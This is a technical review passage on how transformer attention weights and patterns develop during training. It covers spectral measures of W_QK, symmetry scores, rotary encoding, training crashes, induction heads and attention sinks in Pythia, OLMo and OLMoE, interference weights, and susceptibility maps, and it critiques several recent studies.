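Each channel measures how far the attending token's vector points along $u_i$ and how far the attended token's vector points along $v_i$, then multiplies these two numbers and $\sigma_i$ together. A head in Pythia-1.4B has at most 128 channels because its queries and keys have 128 numbers each. Rotating the residual stream changes the pixels in a picture of $W_{QK}$ but not the matrix's singular values, so the singular values can be compared between models in ways the pixels can't.

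Stable rank reduces the list of singular values to one number, which estimates how many channels share the matrix's strength:

$$r_s = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give (9 + 1 + 1)/9 = 11/9, or about 1.2, because one channel dominates. Doubling all three changes nothing.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses another summary, effective rank, which counts the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares. The two can disagree widely:

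| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 30, 1, 1 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 10, then 127 ones | 2.27 | 126 |

In the last row, stable rank suggests that about two channels matter, but the 127 small channels together hold more than half of the sum of squares. A fall in stable rank can therefore mean that one channel has grown while the others have stayed the same. Neither number shows which directions the channels use or what they do.

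### How 384 heads changed over 154 checkpoints

The Pythia models come with about 154 checkpoints each. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, a work in progress, uses them to follow $W_{QK}$ in every head of Pythia-1.4B. One of its heatmaps has a column for each head and a row for each checkpoint, with colour showing the stable rank of $W_{QK}$. It covers the whole training history in about 59,000 cells, whereas plotting every entry of the $W_{QK}$ matrices at a single checkpoint would take 1.6 billion.

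In the heads examined closely, one singular value comes to dominate almost as soon as training begins. Other singular values then grow and the distribution flattens, before narrowing again to a different extent in each head. In the first layer, stable rank drops suddenly, usually reaching its lowest point before step 20,000 of 143,000, then rises slowly and levels off. Across the model, stable rank collapses early and partly recovers in most heads, but in some it doesn't recover.

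The heads in a layer also grow less alike. The researcher measured the standard deviation of the entries in each head's $W_{QK}$, and the differences between heads in the same layer grew over roughly the first 20,000 steps and then persisted. In some heads the standard deviation rose steadily to its final value, in others it overshot, and in a few it stayed near its starting value for much of training and then changed quickly. This would be expected if heads take on different roles, but the researcher hasn't yet compared the weight statistics with what the heads do.

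A plot of singular values can mislead when it labels curves by rank. In one plot of a head in layer 12, the largest value (plotted as its square) peaks around step 30,000 and begins to fall while the second largest rises towards it. As they approach each other, both curves turn around. The strengths of the two channels may really have changed this way, or the weaker channel may have overtaken the stronger one. If it did, the labels would switch and the crossing would look like a bounce. The researcher proposes checking whether the directions associated with the two curves also switch.

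In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention matrices similarly fell sharply early in language training and then levelled off. Models that had first trained on symbolic data, such as formal derivations, generally began language training with a lower stable rank. The curve therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

More careful measurements only partly support Swift's impression that the weights settle early. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-2 models and two Llama models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which keeps the shape of the distribution and discards its overall size. The shape came close to its final form early, while the weights were still far from their final values. A screen of weights can therefore keep the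 same general texture while the individual pixels change.

In GPT-2 small, the shape changed by up to about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps, when the loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that, it changed by around 0.0001 per step, and the loss fell much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simplified one-layer model that the shape must stabilise as the weights grow, and that this limits how fast the loss can fall. Their proof assumes that the weights always grow.

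However, they measured similarity to the final state with cosine similarity, which inflates the scores of the singular values. It is close to zero for two unrelated sets of random weights, but even quite different lists of singular values score highly because the values are all positive and sorted by size. For example, the lists (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Small steps can also add up, since 10,000 changes of 0.0001 in the same direction would transform the distribution. The slow recovery in Pythia is therefore compatible with a distribution that looks almost stationary from one step to the next.

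### Symmetry and direction

Singular values don't reveal whether a head treats the attending and attended tokens alike. If $W_{QK}$ is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own mirror image across the diagonal, token A's score for B is the same as B's score for A. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, split the matrix into a symmetric part $M_s$ and an antisymmetric part $M_n$, whose mirror image has the opposite sign. A symmetry score then compares them:

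$$s = \frac{\|M_s\|^2 - \|M_n\|^2}{\|M\|^2}$$

Here the double bars with a square mean the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and about 0 for a random one. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which changes the scale but not the comparisons.) For example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

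has a score of (10 − 2)/12, or 0.67.

Saponati and colleagues found that the query-key matrices $W_{QK}$ are more symmetric in models such as BERT, which use context on both sides of a token, than in models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which predict the next token. They attribute this to the training updates. When token $i$ helps to predict token $j$, training adds a multiple of $x_j x_i^{\top}$ to $W_{QK}$. In BERT, $j$ also helps to predict $i$, which adds roughly the transpose, while next-token models get only the first update.

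The causal models instead had a few columns with unusually large entries. Each column corresponds to one coordinate of the attended token's vector, so a few coordinates strongly influence the scores, regardless of which token is attending. Unlike the symmetry score, this measure depends on the axes of the residual stream, because a rotation could spread a large column over many others. It is informative only because trained models use some axes differently from others, as massive activations also show.

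The differences appeared gradually when Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch. They then tested whether symmetry is useful by initializing BERT-like models with symmetric matrices. This reduced the training needed to reach the ordinary models' final loss by 26–73% in four-layer models, depending on the dataset, and by 0–35% in 12-layer models. But if the query and key matrices start out equal, each token also initially attends more to itself and similar tokens, which could help for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Starting with the key matrix equal to minus the query matrix would separate the two explanations, because the product would still be symmetric but tokens would no longer attend more to themselves.

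Saponati and colleagues used one matrix per layer, which hides differences between heads. Li measured each head of GPT-2 small and found that previous-token heads tend to be less symmetric and induction heads more symmetric. Li had predicted the opposite for induction heads. They can be symmetric because a previous-token head first copies information about each token to the next position, so an induction head only has to match the current token with copied information about the same token.

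Summed over GPT-2's heads, keeping only the antisymmetric part of each head's matrix damaged predictions 6.7 times as much as keeping only the symmetric part. But for one induction head, removing the antisymmetric part raised the loss on repeated text from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the spectral measures Li tried predicted which heads would depend on the antisymmetric part.

### What rotary encoding hides

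Pythia and Llama encode position by rotating queries and keys (rotary position encoding), so the score for two tokens $\Delta$ places apart is

$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{\Delta}W_K\,x_k$$

where $R_{\Delta}$ is the rotation for that distance. There is a different combined matrix for every distance, and the plain $W_{QK}$ is exact only for a token's attention to itself. Suppose a pair of numbers is (1, 0) in both the query and the key and rotates by 1 radian per token. It adds 1 to the score at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. A drawing of $W_{QK}$ shows only the first of these contributions. Pythia rotates a quarter of each head's numbers, so $W_{QK}$ describes the other three quarters correctly at every distance, while in Llama 3 8B all of them rotate.

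Li showed how much this can hide by training two-layer models with rotary encoding and forcing $W_{QK}$ to be symmetric. The models still formed previous-token heads, whose scores depended on distance in the same way as in unconstrained models. These heads were clearly directional even though the symmetric matrix was not. Their directionality came from a part of the rotated product that cancels out at distance 0. Removing that part from one previous-token head in Pythia-410m raised the loss on repeated text from 0.52 to 2.24, and doing the same to a head in Pythia-1.4B and one in Llama 3 8B impaired them too. Anyone comparing two rotary models by their plain $W_{QK}$ could therefore miss an important difference or mistake different heads for similar ones.

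### Successful and failed training runs

Training sometimes crashes, meaning that the loss suddenly rises and the model doesn't recover. To prevent this, developers usually begin with a warmup, in which they gradually increase the learning rate (the size of each training step). *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares runs that had a warmup with runs that crashed without one. It plots up to 15 quantities over time, including the largest singular value of $W_{QK}$, for GPT models and vision transformers.

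| Largest singular value of $W_{QK}$ | Successful run | Crashed run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 60 | About 20,000 |
| Vision transformer | About 16,000 | 200,000–300,000 |

In the successful runs, the value rose and then oscillated around a moderate level, while in the crashed runs it rose gradually and then sharply as the loss diverged. No single threshold separates success from failure, because the successful vision transformer's value is close to that of the crashed GPT. Qi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model differ because every token provides a training signal in GPT, whereas an image provides only one label. The two vision transformers differed in size, so the GPT runs are a better comparison of successful and crashed training.

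The crashed models also had nearly all of their sum of squared singular values in fewer than 10 channels, while in successful models it was spread over all the channels. Such concentration alone doesn't mean that a run is failing, since Pythia's heads passed through a similar stage early in training and most of them partly recovered.

Very large singular values affect attention through the softmax. If one token's scaled score exceeds another's by 10, it receives about 22,000 times as much attention. In the crashed models, each row of the attention map ended up with nearly all its weight on one token. The same few tokens dominated many rows, so the heatmaps turned into a few sharp vertical lines.

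In some healthy heads, each token also attends almost entirely to one token, but that token is itself, so the map shows little except the main diagonal. Qi and colleagues call this a benign collapse and the vertical pattern a malignant one. Entropy, a common measure of how widely attention is spread, is close to zero for both. The two differ in rank, which is full when every token attends only to itself and 1 when every token attends only to the first.

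In a language model, even the vertical pattern can come from a healthy attention sink instead of a crash. The two look much the same in a single map, but the training history of $W_{QK}$ and the loss can be used to tell them apart.

Qi and colleagues explain the crash as a feedback loop. When the tokens' vectors become too similar, the training updates to $W_{QK}$ concentrate on a few directions. The attention maps then concentrate on a few tokens, which makes the vectors in the next layer more alike. To interrupt the loop, they reduced the learning rate for a matrix whenever an update would have increased its largest singular value by more than a small fraction (1% for GPT). With this limit, models needed no warmup and performed about as well as ordinary ones. GPT-2 small reached a loss of 2.840, compared with 2.848 with a warmup.

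The result supports the claim that rapid growth in singular values causes crashes. It doesn't show that $W_{QK}$ in particular is responsible, because the limit applied to the other matrices too, and some of the resulting learning rates rose gradually like an ordinary warmup. Applying the limit only to the query and key matrices would be a more specific test.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* used singular values as a routine check for collapse in the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 steps. It found no collapse, since the effective rank stayed well above 1. That criterion is lenient, because a matrix with its strength spread over only nine channels would pass, and Qi and colleagues' crashed models had about nine in $W_{QK}$.

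### A previous-token head before it forms

Li tested whether one could predict from the weights which head was about to become a previous-token head, using 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Li wrote down the question and the planned analysis beforehand. In each model, Li identified the main previous-token head at the end of training and traced it back to the beginning.

At first, every head's spectrum looked random. The future previous-token head had a behaviour score of 0.37 by step 512 and 0.95 by step 1,000, in both models. The main spectral sign was the share of the head's rotary component that distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. At step 512, when the head was already forming, it ranked above only 3–4% of the heads in the model on this measure. By step 1,000, it ranked above at least 90%.

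Li therefore concluded that the future head could not be reliably identified from its spectrum before it formed. The spectral sign appeared together with the behaviour, which researchers can also detect directly in attention patterns. There was no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a brief early sign could have gone unnoticed. Other measures of the weights might also identify the head earlier.

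The ranking also makes the change look larger than it was, since the share itself rose only from 0.500 at the start of training to 0.578 at the end. Other spectral differences between the previous-token heads and the rest widened slowly after the heads had formed. The distinctive spectrum of a finished head therefore comes partly from later training, and a clear pattern in finished weights may not have been there when the head began to work.

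### Large weights that do harm

A weight's size can be misleading even when both of its ends have a clear meaning. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights", which directly connect tokens, positions, features and output words. These are the transformer's version of expanded weights. At one pixel per weight, the original model would cover less than a tenth of an 8K screen, while the virtual weights would fill about ten screens.

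The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token raises the score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that harm predictions or have no useful effect.

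They arise because the model has more tokens than dimensions. Its residual stream has 256 numbers, so at most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Suppose "IN" writes the vector (1, 0) and the output vector for "E" is also (1, 0), so "E" gets a score of 1. If the output vector for "utions" has to be (1.5, 2) to give the right scores after other tokens, "utions" gets a score of 1.5 from "IN" as a side effect. This need not harm the model's predictions, as long as its other components lower the score for "utions" whenever "IN" appears.

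Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of each virtual weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities over ordinary text. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size removed it from the top of the list and put "E" in second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

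Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and sensibly linked the feature to fragments of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest incoming weights came from positions in the text, but an opposing contribution through the attention heads almost cancelled them. A heatmap of the weights would suggest that this feature depends on position, because it would not show the cancellation.

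Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average, and removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. The model was tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the proportions may differ in larger or longer-trained models. After the 70% cut, about 99 million virtual weights remain, enough to fill three 8K screens at one pixel per weight.

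## Attention patterns during the training of three one-billion-parameter models

Researchers can follow attention patterns through training just as they follow weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads by giving every head an induction score at each saved checkpoint. In models with at least two layers, the scores of some heads rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is within the first 1–2% of training for a large model.

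### The bump in the loss

The models also became better at using context in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The gap was less than 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, where the loss fell unusually fast. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

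To test whether induction heads caused the better use of context, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They built the previous-token head's work into the keys themselves, so that one layer was enough, by mixing each token's key with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma\,k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns the share $\sigma$ for each head. One-layer models, which otherwise never improve much with context, now did so, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.

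This is better evidence than timing alone, but the change made less difference in large models. The largest models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each and no ablations. Something more general, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the induction heads and the better use of context.

The timing of induction heads also depends on the data. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same starting point. For 500 steps, they gave four times the usual weight to tokens that continue a repeated pattern. This delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming when done near the start of training. When the change came after 4,000 or 5,000 steps, induction heads formed as early as step 5,000 instead of at about step 7,000.

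### From a heatmap to one number

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared three open models to find out whether attention sinks appear at the same time as induction heads. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts that sends each token through 8 of 64 feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

| | Heads | Tokens in training | First checkpoint |
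|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 300 billion | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3,048 billion | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 5,117 billion | 20 billion tokens |

Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists only nine for two of the models and eight for the third. Drawing every head at every checkpoint for all 2,000 test sequences would take more than ten million heatmaps.

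Each test sequence has 256 tokens. It contains a random pair A B among other random tokens and ends with a second A. An induction head should attend from the final A to B, so only one row of the heatmap matters. Xu averages that row's attention to B over the sequences and computes a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{\text{average attention to the other positions}}$$

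If a head gives 0.2 of its attention to B and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 positions, its score is about 64. The same row also gives scores for the first token (for a sink), the previous token, the current token, and the earlier A (for a "duplicate-token" head). Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its induction score is at least 50, and as a sink if the first token is its highest-scoring target, with a score of at least 30.

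The method comes from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Its printed formula divides by an even share of attention, which would limit scores to 255. But the paper reports scores of 27,776 and higher, so the actual calculation must use the attention measured at other positions, as in the formula above.

Either way, a score of 30 requires only about a tenth of the head's attention if the rest is spread evenly. Barbero and colleagues' threshold was 0.8, so many of Xu's sink heads may have a much fainter stripe. The percentages in the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

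Plotting a score at each checkpoint gives one curve per head. A grid of heads by checkpoints, like the one for stable rank, shows a whole model at once. The grids for all three models have about 6,400 cells in total.

Xu's second number, the participation ratio, doesn't require choosing a target. It measures how varied a head's output is at the final A. The 2,000 output vectors form a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, and

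$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the head writes in the same direction for every sequence, and 2 if it writes in two equally strong directions. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1.8.

In the companion paper, Xu drew a grid of this ratio over time for all 128 heads of a 51-million-parameter model that was learning to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer stood out because their ratios rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by step 1,000, just as the model learned the task. At step 4,000, removing those four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 85%. So in this small model, the grid was enough to find the important heads.

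The ratio is less specific in larger models. Xu notes that many heads with a high ratio in the 1B models have other functions. Heads in Pythia's first layer start training with a ratio of about 60, because untrained attention is spread over random tokens.

### Sinks begin in the middle layers

No head in the first two layers of any of the three models counted as a sink at any checkpoint, and in Pythia the same was true of the first four layers. Sinks first appeared in higher layers and spread from there. At 117 billion tokens, OLMo had 19 sink heads, all in its fourth, fifth and sixth layers. Its third layer had none until the next checkpoint, and OLMoE's third layer had none until about halfway through training.

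Xu regards the empty first two layers as a limit set by the architecture, because the vectors there still hold little information from other tokens. That seems too general, since Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer and usually attends to the first token.

The share of sink heads grew in all three models. Xu describes the growth as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and as gradual in the other two. In OLMo, the share rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two adjacent checkpoints in the study. The table compares this jump with the main rise in each of the other models. Its last two columns show averages over each interval, in percentage points.

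| | Start | End | Rise per billion tokens | Rise per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10.9% at 6 billion | 46.1% at 80 billion | 0.48 | 10 |
| OLMo 1B | 7.4% at 117 billion | 70.3% at 264 billion | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3.5% at 20 billion | 42.2% at 104 billion | 0.46 | 16 |

The three models gained attention sinks at nearly the same average rate per token. OLMo's rise looks sudden because it came later, and Xu plots training on a logarithmic axis, with checkpoints spaced farther apart as training goes on. By then, consecutive checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training. The rise was steep relative to how long OLMo had already trained, which may be a real difference between the models. But these two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether the rise took 147 billion tokens or 5 billion.

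Counting heads above a threshold can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If a hundred heads' scores all drift from 25 to 35, the number above 30 goes from zero to a hundred, although no head has changed much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar effect in a controlled experiment, in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and together produced a sharp change in the model's performance. Plotting all the scores at each checkpoint, instead of the share above 30, would show whether this happened in OLMo.

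### What closely spaced checkpoints show

The remedy for wide gaps is to save the model more often. Lee and colleagues wanted to study how induction forms in Pythia's 14-million-parameter version, but the public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They therefore trained the model again and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. (The copy wasn't exact, because the data came in a different order and the hardware was different.)

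At this resolution, they saw the induction scores of the relevant heads begin to rise just before a jump in influence, an estimate of how much training on one token affects the loss on another. Influence rose sharply between repeated tokens in different sequences and stayed low for tokens that weren't repeated. The jump remained sharp with closely spaced checkpoints, so gaps between checkpoints did not cause it. Nobody has made the same check for OLMo's sinks.

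In Pythia 1B, wider spacing between checkpoints made it harder to date when induction appeared. The head that became the strongest induction head had a score of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint in the main study, 6.3 billion. But Xu also measured the model at 2.1 billion tokens to see how high scores go for randomly chosen targets, and at least one head already had an induction score of 125. Pythia's other public checkpoints could narrow the date further without any new training.

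The earlier date weakens another of Xu's findings, that the participation ratio rises before the attention pattern appears. For the same head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, and the induction score passed 50 by 6.3 billion, which Xu calculates as a twelvefold lead. If this was the head that scored 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, the lead was at most fourfold.

All ten heads that Xu checked had a raised ratio at or before the checkpoint where their induction score passed 50. However, Xu chose them because they were induction heads at the end of training. To use the ratio as a forecast, we would need to know how many other heads show the same rise but become something else. Li tried a similar forecast, using a head's weight spectrum to identify it as a future previous-token head, but failed.

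Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* announces frequent checkpoints from the start of a newer model's training, which future studies could use.

### Whether induction comes before sinks

Xu's main conclusion is that induction heads and sinks form in two separate transitions. In OLMo and OLMoE, it took 10–20 times as many tokens for half of all heads to become sinks as it took for three induction heads to appear. This compares the start of one process with the middle of another, because three heads is about 1% of the total in these models and half is 128. The result is different when the threshold is three heads for both. Each entry is the number of tokens, in billions, at the first checkpoint in the study where the model had reached the milestone.

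| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 3 sink heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

On the equal measure, only OLMo has a visible gap between the appearance of induction heads and sink heads, a factor of about five. In Pythia, both appeared between the same two checkpoints. OLMoE already had both at its first public checkpoint, so their order is unknown. The table does support the weaker claim that sinks keep spreading through all three models long after the first induction heads form.

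### Heads that lose the induction pattern

The number of induction heads settled early, but the set of heads changed. Xu compared the set that first passed the threshold with the set at the end of training, using Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

The same overlap can arise in different ways. In OLMo, one head passed first and two joined it later, so the overlap is 1/3 even though no head dropped out. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern, with their scores falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head's score rose from 25 to 165. Heads that became sinks, however, stayed sinks in every model.

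A picture of only the final induction heads would not show this turnover. Within the first 2% of training, two of three final heads in Pythia and OLMo and at least half of OLMoE's four had passed the threshold. An analysis of an early checkpoint would therefore find most of the final heads, but it would also include heads that later do something else.

To test whether heads that had lost the pattern still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured how often the model predicted B after the final A. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

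| Heads removed | What they became | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that lost the pattern | Sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | – | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that lost the pattern | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another of these | Sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: a head that never had the pattern | Duplicate-token head throughout | – | −3.2 |

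Heads that became sinks stopped contributing to the task, while those that became duplicate-token heads still contributed. Removing random heads from the same layer as the head in the last row lowered accuracy by only 0.48 points on average (standard deviation 0.48). A head can therefore matter for induction without ever showing the induction pattern, so a search based on that pattern will miss such heads.

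The changes are small because the final models rarely solve this task. Pythia predicts B in 81 of the 2,000 sequences (4.1%) and OLMoE in 96 (4.8%). A loss of 3.2 points is two thirds of OLMoE's correct answers. Both models must have been right more than 10% of the time early in training, so they became worse at the task. Learning more about ordinary text may have made them less likely to predict that a random pair will repeat. OLMo's final accuracy is 1%, too low for an ablation to reveal much. The probability of B would be a more sensitive measure, because it can change even when B isn't the model's top prediction.

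Xu's explanation is that duplicate-token heads carry out the first step of induction, finding the earlier occurrence of A. The usual two-head mechanism relies on a previous-token head instead, so the duplicate-token heads may support a second route to the same answer. Patching their output into particular later heads would show where the information goes. The finding also comes from only one model, since Pythia's heads all became sinks and none of OLMo's dropped out.

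Turnover isn't unique to these models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites other work in which the heads responsible for an ability changed while the ability persisted. In one case, induction heads turned into heads that help a model pick up a task from a few examples. Xu's random sequences would not detect those later heads.

### What else differs between the models

Xu chose the three models so that Pythia and OLMo would differ only in their training data, and OLMo and OLMoE only in whether they use a mixture of experts. Xu reports that Pythia was trained on the Pile and the other two on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text. But Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) states that OLMo 1B was trained in stages on an improved version of a different corpus, Dolma. If so, OLMo and OLMoE differ in both data and architecture, and Xu's conclusion that the mixture of experts smoothed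 the growth of sinks doesn't follow.

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo has a similar problem. The models come from different architecture families, Pythia has half as many heads, and their context lengths are 2,048 tokens for Pythia and 4,096 for OLMo. In the minimal task that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. Ordinary text differs greatly from that task, but context length could still have caused differences that Xu attributes to the corpus.

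The effect of data is easier to isolate within one model. In the companion paper, Xu followed a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model whose developers switched it from one web corpus to another after 17,600 steps. The same five induction heads were present before the switch and 8,000 steps after it, and the share of sink heads was 20.1% both times. This suggests that a late switch between similar corpora has little effect, but provides no evidence about training on different corpora from the start.

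Chance also affects which heads stand out. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds. In one run, the heads that stood out were all in the first layer, while in the other five they were in the last three layers. Each 1B model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much its sink curve would vary between runs.

Xu measures training in tokens but doesn't say which tokenizers the models use, so positions on the horizontal axis may not be comparable across models. If one tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens than another, its model reaches the same point in the text 20% later on the axis. A mismatch of that size couldn't explain why half of OLMoE's heads were sinks only after 419 billion tokens, and it wouldn't affect the ratio between two milestones in one model, but it could matter for finer comparisons.

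A mismatch between the tokenizers would also affect the test sequences. Xu drew the tokens for these sequences by number, from 100 to 9,999, and the same number can stand for a common word in one vocabulary and a fragment in another. Running all three tokenizers on the same sample of text and comparing the token counts and numbering would show whether they match.

The models also take different numbers of training steps to process the same number of tokens. OLMoE processes about 4.2 million tokens per step, twice as many as the other two, so at 21 billion tokens it has taken 5,000 steps and Pythia 10,000. Plotting the sink curves against steps as well as tokens would show which differences depend on the choice of axis. Attributing the remaining differences to data or architecture would require training models that differ in only one of the two, with the same tokenizer and several seeds each.

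## Mapping a small model's development with UMAP

Xu's scores can track only patterns that someone has defined in advance. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, instead measured how every attention head in a small model relates to the prediction of many tokens. They used UMAP to map these measurements at several points in training. The maps showed signs of the induction heads forming, and also a structure among spacing tokens that nobody had noticed before.

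The model has two layers of eight heads, no feed-forward blocks and 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so a space is often a token of its own. Wang and colleagues studied one training run closely and compared it with three others with different random seeds.

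### What a susceptibility measures

Suppose you make many small random changes to one head's weights and record what each does to the model's loss. The head's susceptibility for a token depends on whether the changes that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on that token, and by how much:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\Delta L,\ \ell - L\right]$$

Here $L$ is the overall loss, $\Delta L$ is how much the change to the head raises it, and $\ell$ is the loss on one token in its context. The covariance is positive when the two quantities rise together. The table gives an invented example with four changes to a head.

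| Rise in loss | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| On the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.025 |
| On a token the head doesn't affect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |

Wang and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as the head helping to predict the token ("expression") and a positive one as the head working against it ("suppression"). The last row shows that a positive value doesn't always mean suppression, since the head has no effect on that token and the susceptibility is positive only because the formula subtracts the overall loss. Wang and Murfet (2026) also note in *Patterning* that as induction heads form in this model, the average susceptibilities for induction patterns are positive for all heads. Under the same interpretation, this would mean that even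 the induction heads suppress the patterns they help to predict. It is therefore safer to use the sign to compare heads or tokens than to describe what one head does.

To generate the changes, the researchers start from the trained weights and take small steps that combine random noise, a push towards lower loss and a pull back to the starting point. Changes that greatly increase the loss are therefore rare.

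A susceptibility also estimates how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of the token. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why a covariance can measure this. Adding more of a token to the data makes weight settings with a high loss on that token less likely and settings with a low loss more likely. The average of $\Delta L$ shifts only if these settings also differ in $\Delta L$. Measurements on one trained model can therefore help researchers choose how to change the data for the next.

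### From 16 numbers to a map

Every token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues sampled 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, which gives about 4.2 million numbers per checkpoint. A heatmap with one row per token would need 260,000 rows, so they drew each token as a single point.

UMAP first finds each token's nearest neighbours (45 in the published maps) by comparing the lists of 16 numbers. It then arranges the points in three dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. Wang and colleagues used simple rules to sort the tokens into eight types, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, spacing and induction patterns, and coloured the points by type. An induction token, for example, completes a pair that occurred earlier in the text and is uncommon in general. UMAP doesn't use the colours, so a band of one colour means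 that tokens of that type have similar susceptibilities.

The points form a long, thin body, which Wang and colleagues call a "rainbow serpent". The table shows how it changed. The middle column comes from an earlier study of the same model.

| Step | What the model had begun to learn | The map |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Common pairs of tokens | Thin body with the token types mixed together |
| 9,000 | Longer patterns; previous-token heads forming | Some spacing tokens form a separate cluster; the rest are still mixed |
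| 17,500 | Induction heads forming | Thicker body with bands of colour; the spacing cluster has joined one end |
| 49,900 | End of training | Clear bands; the spacing cluster is a "fin" attached in two places |

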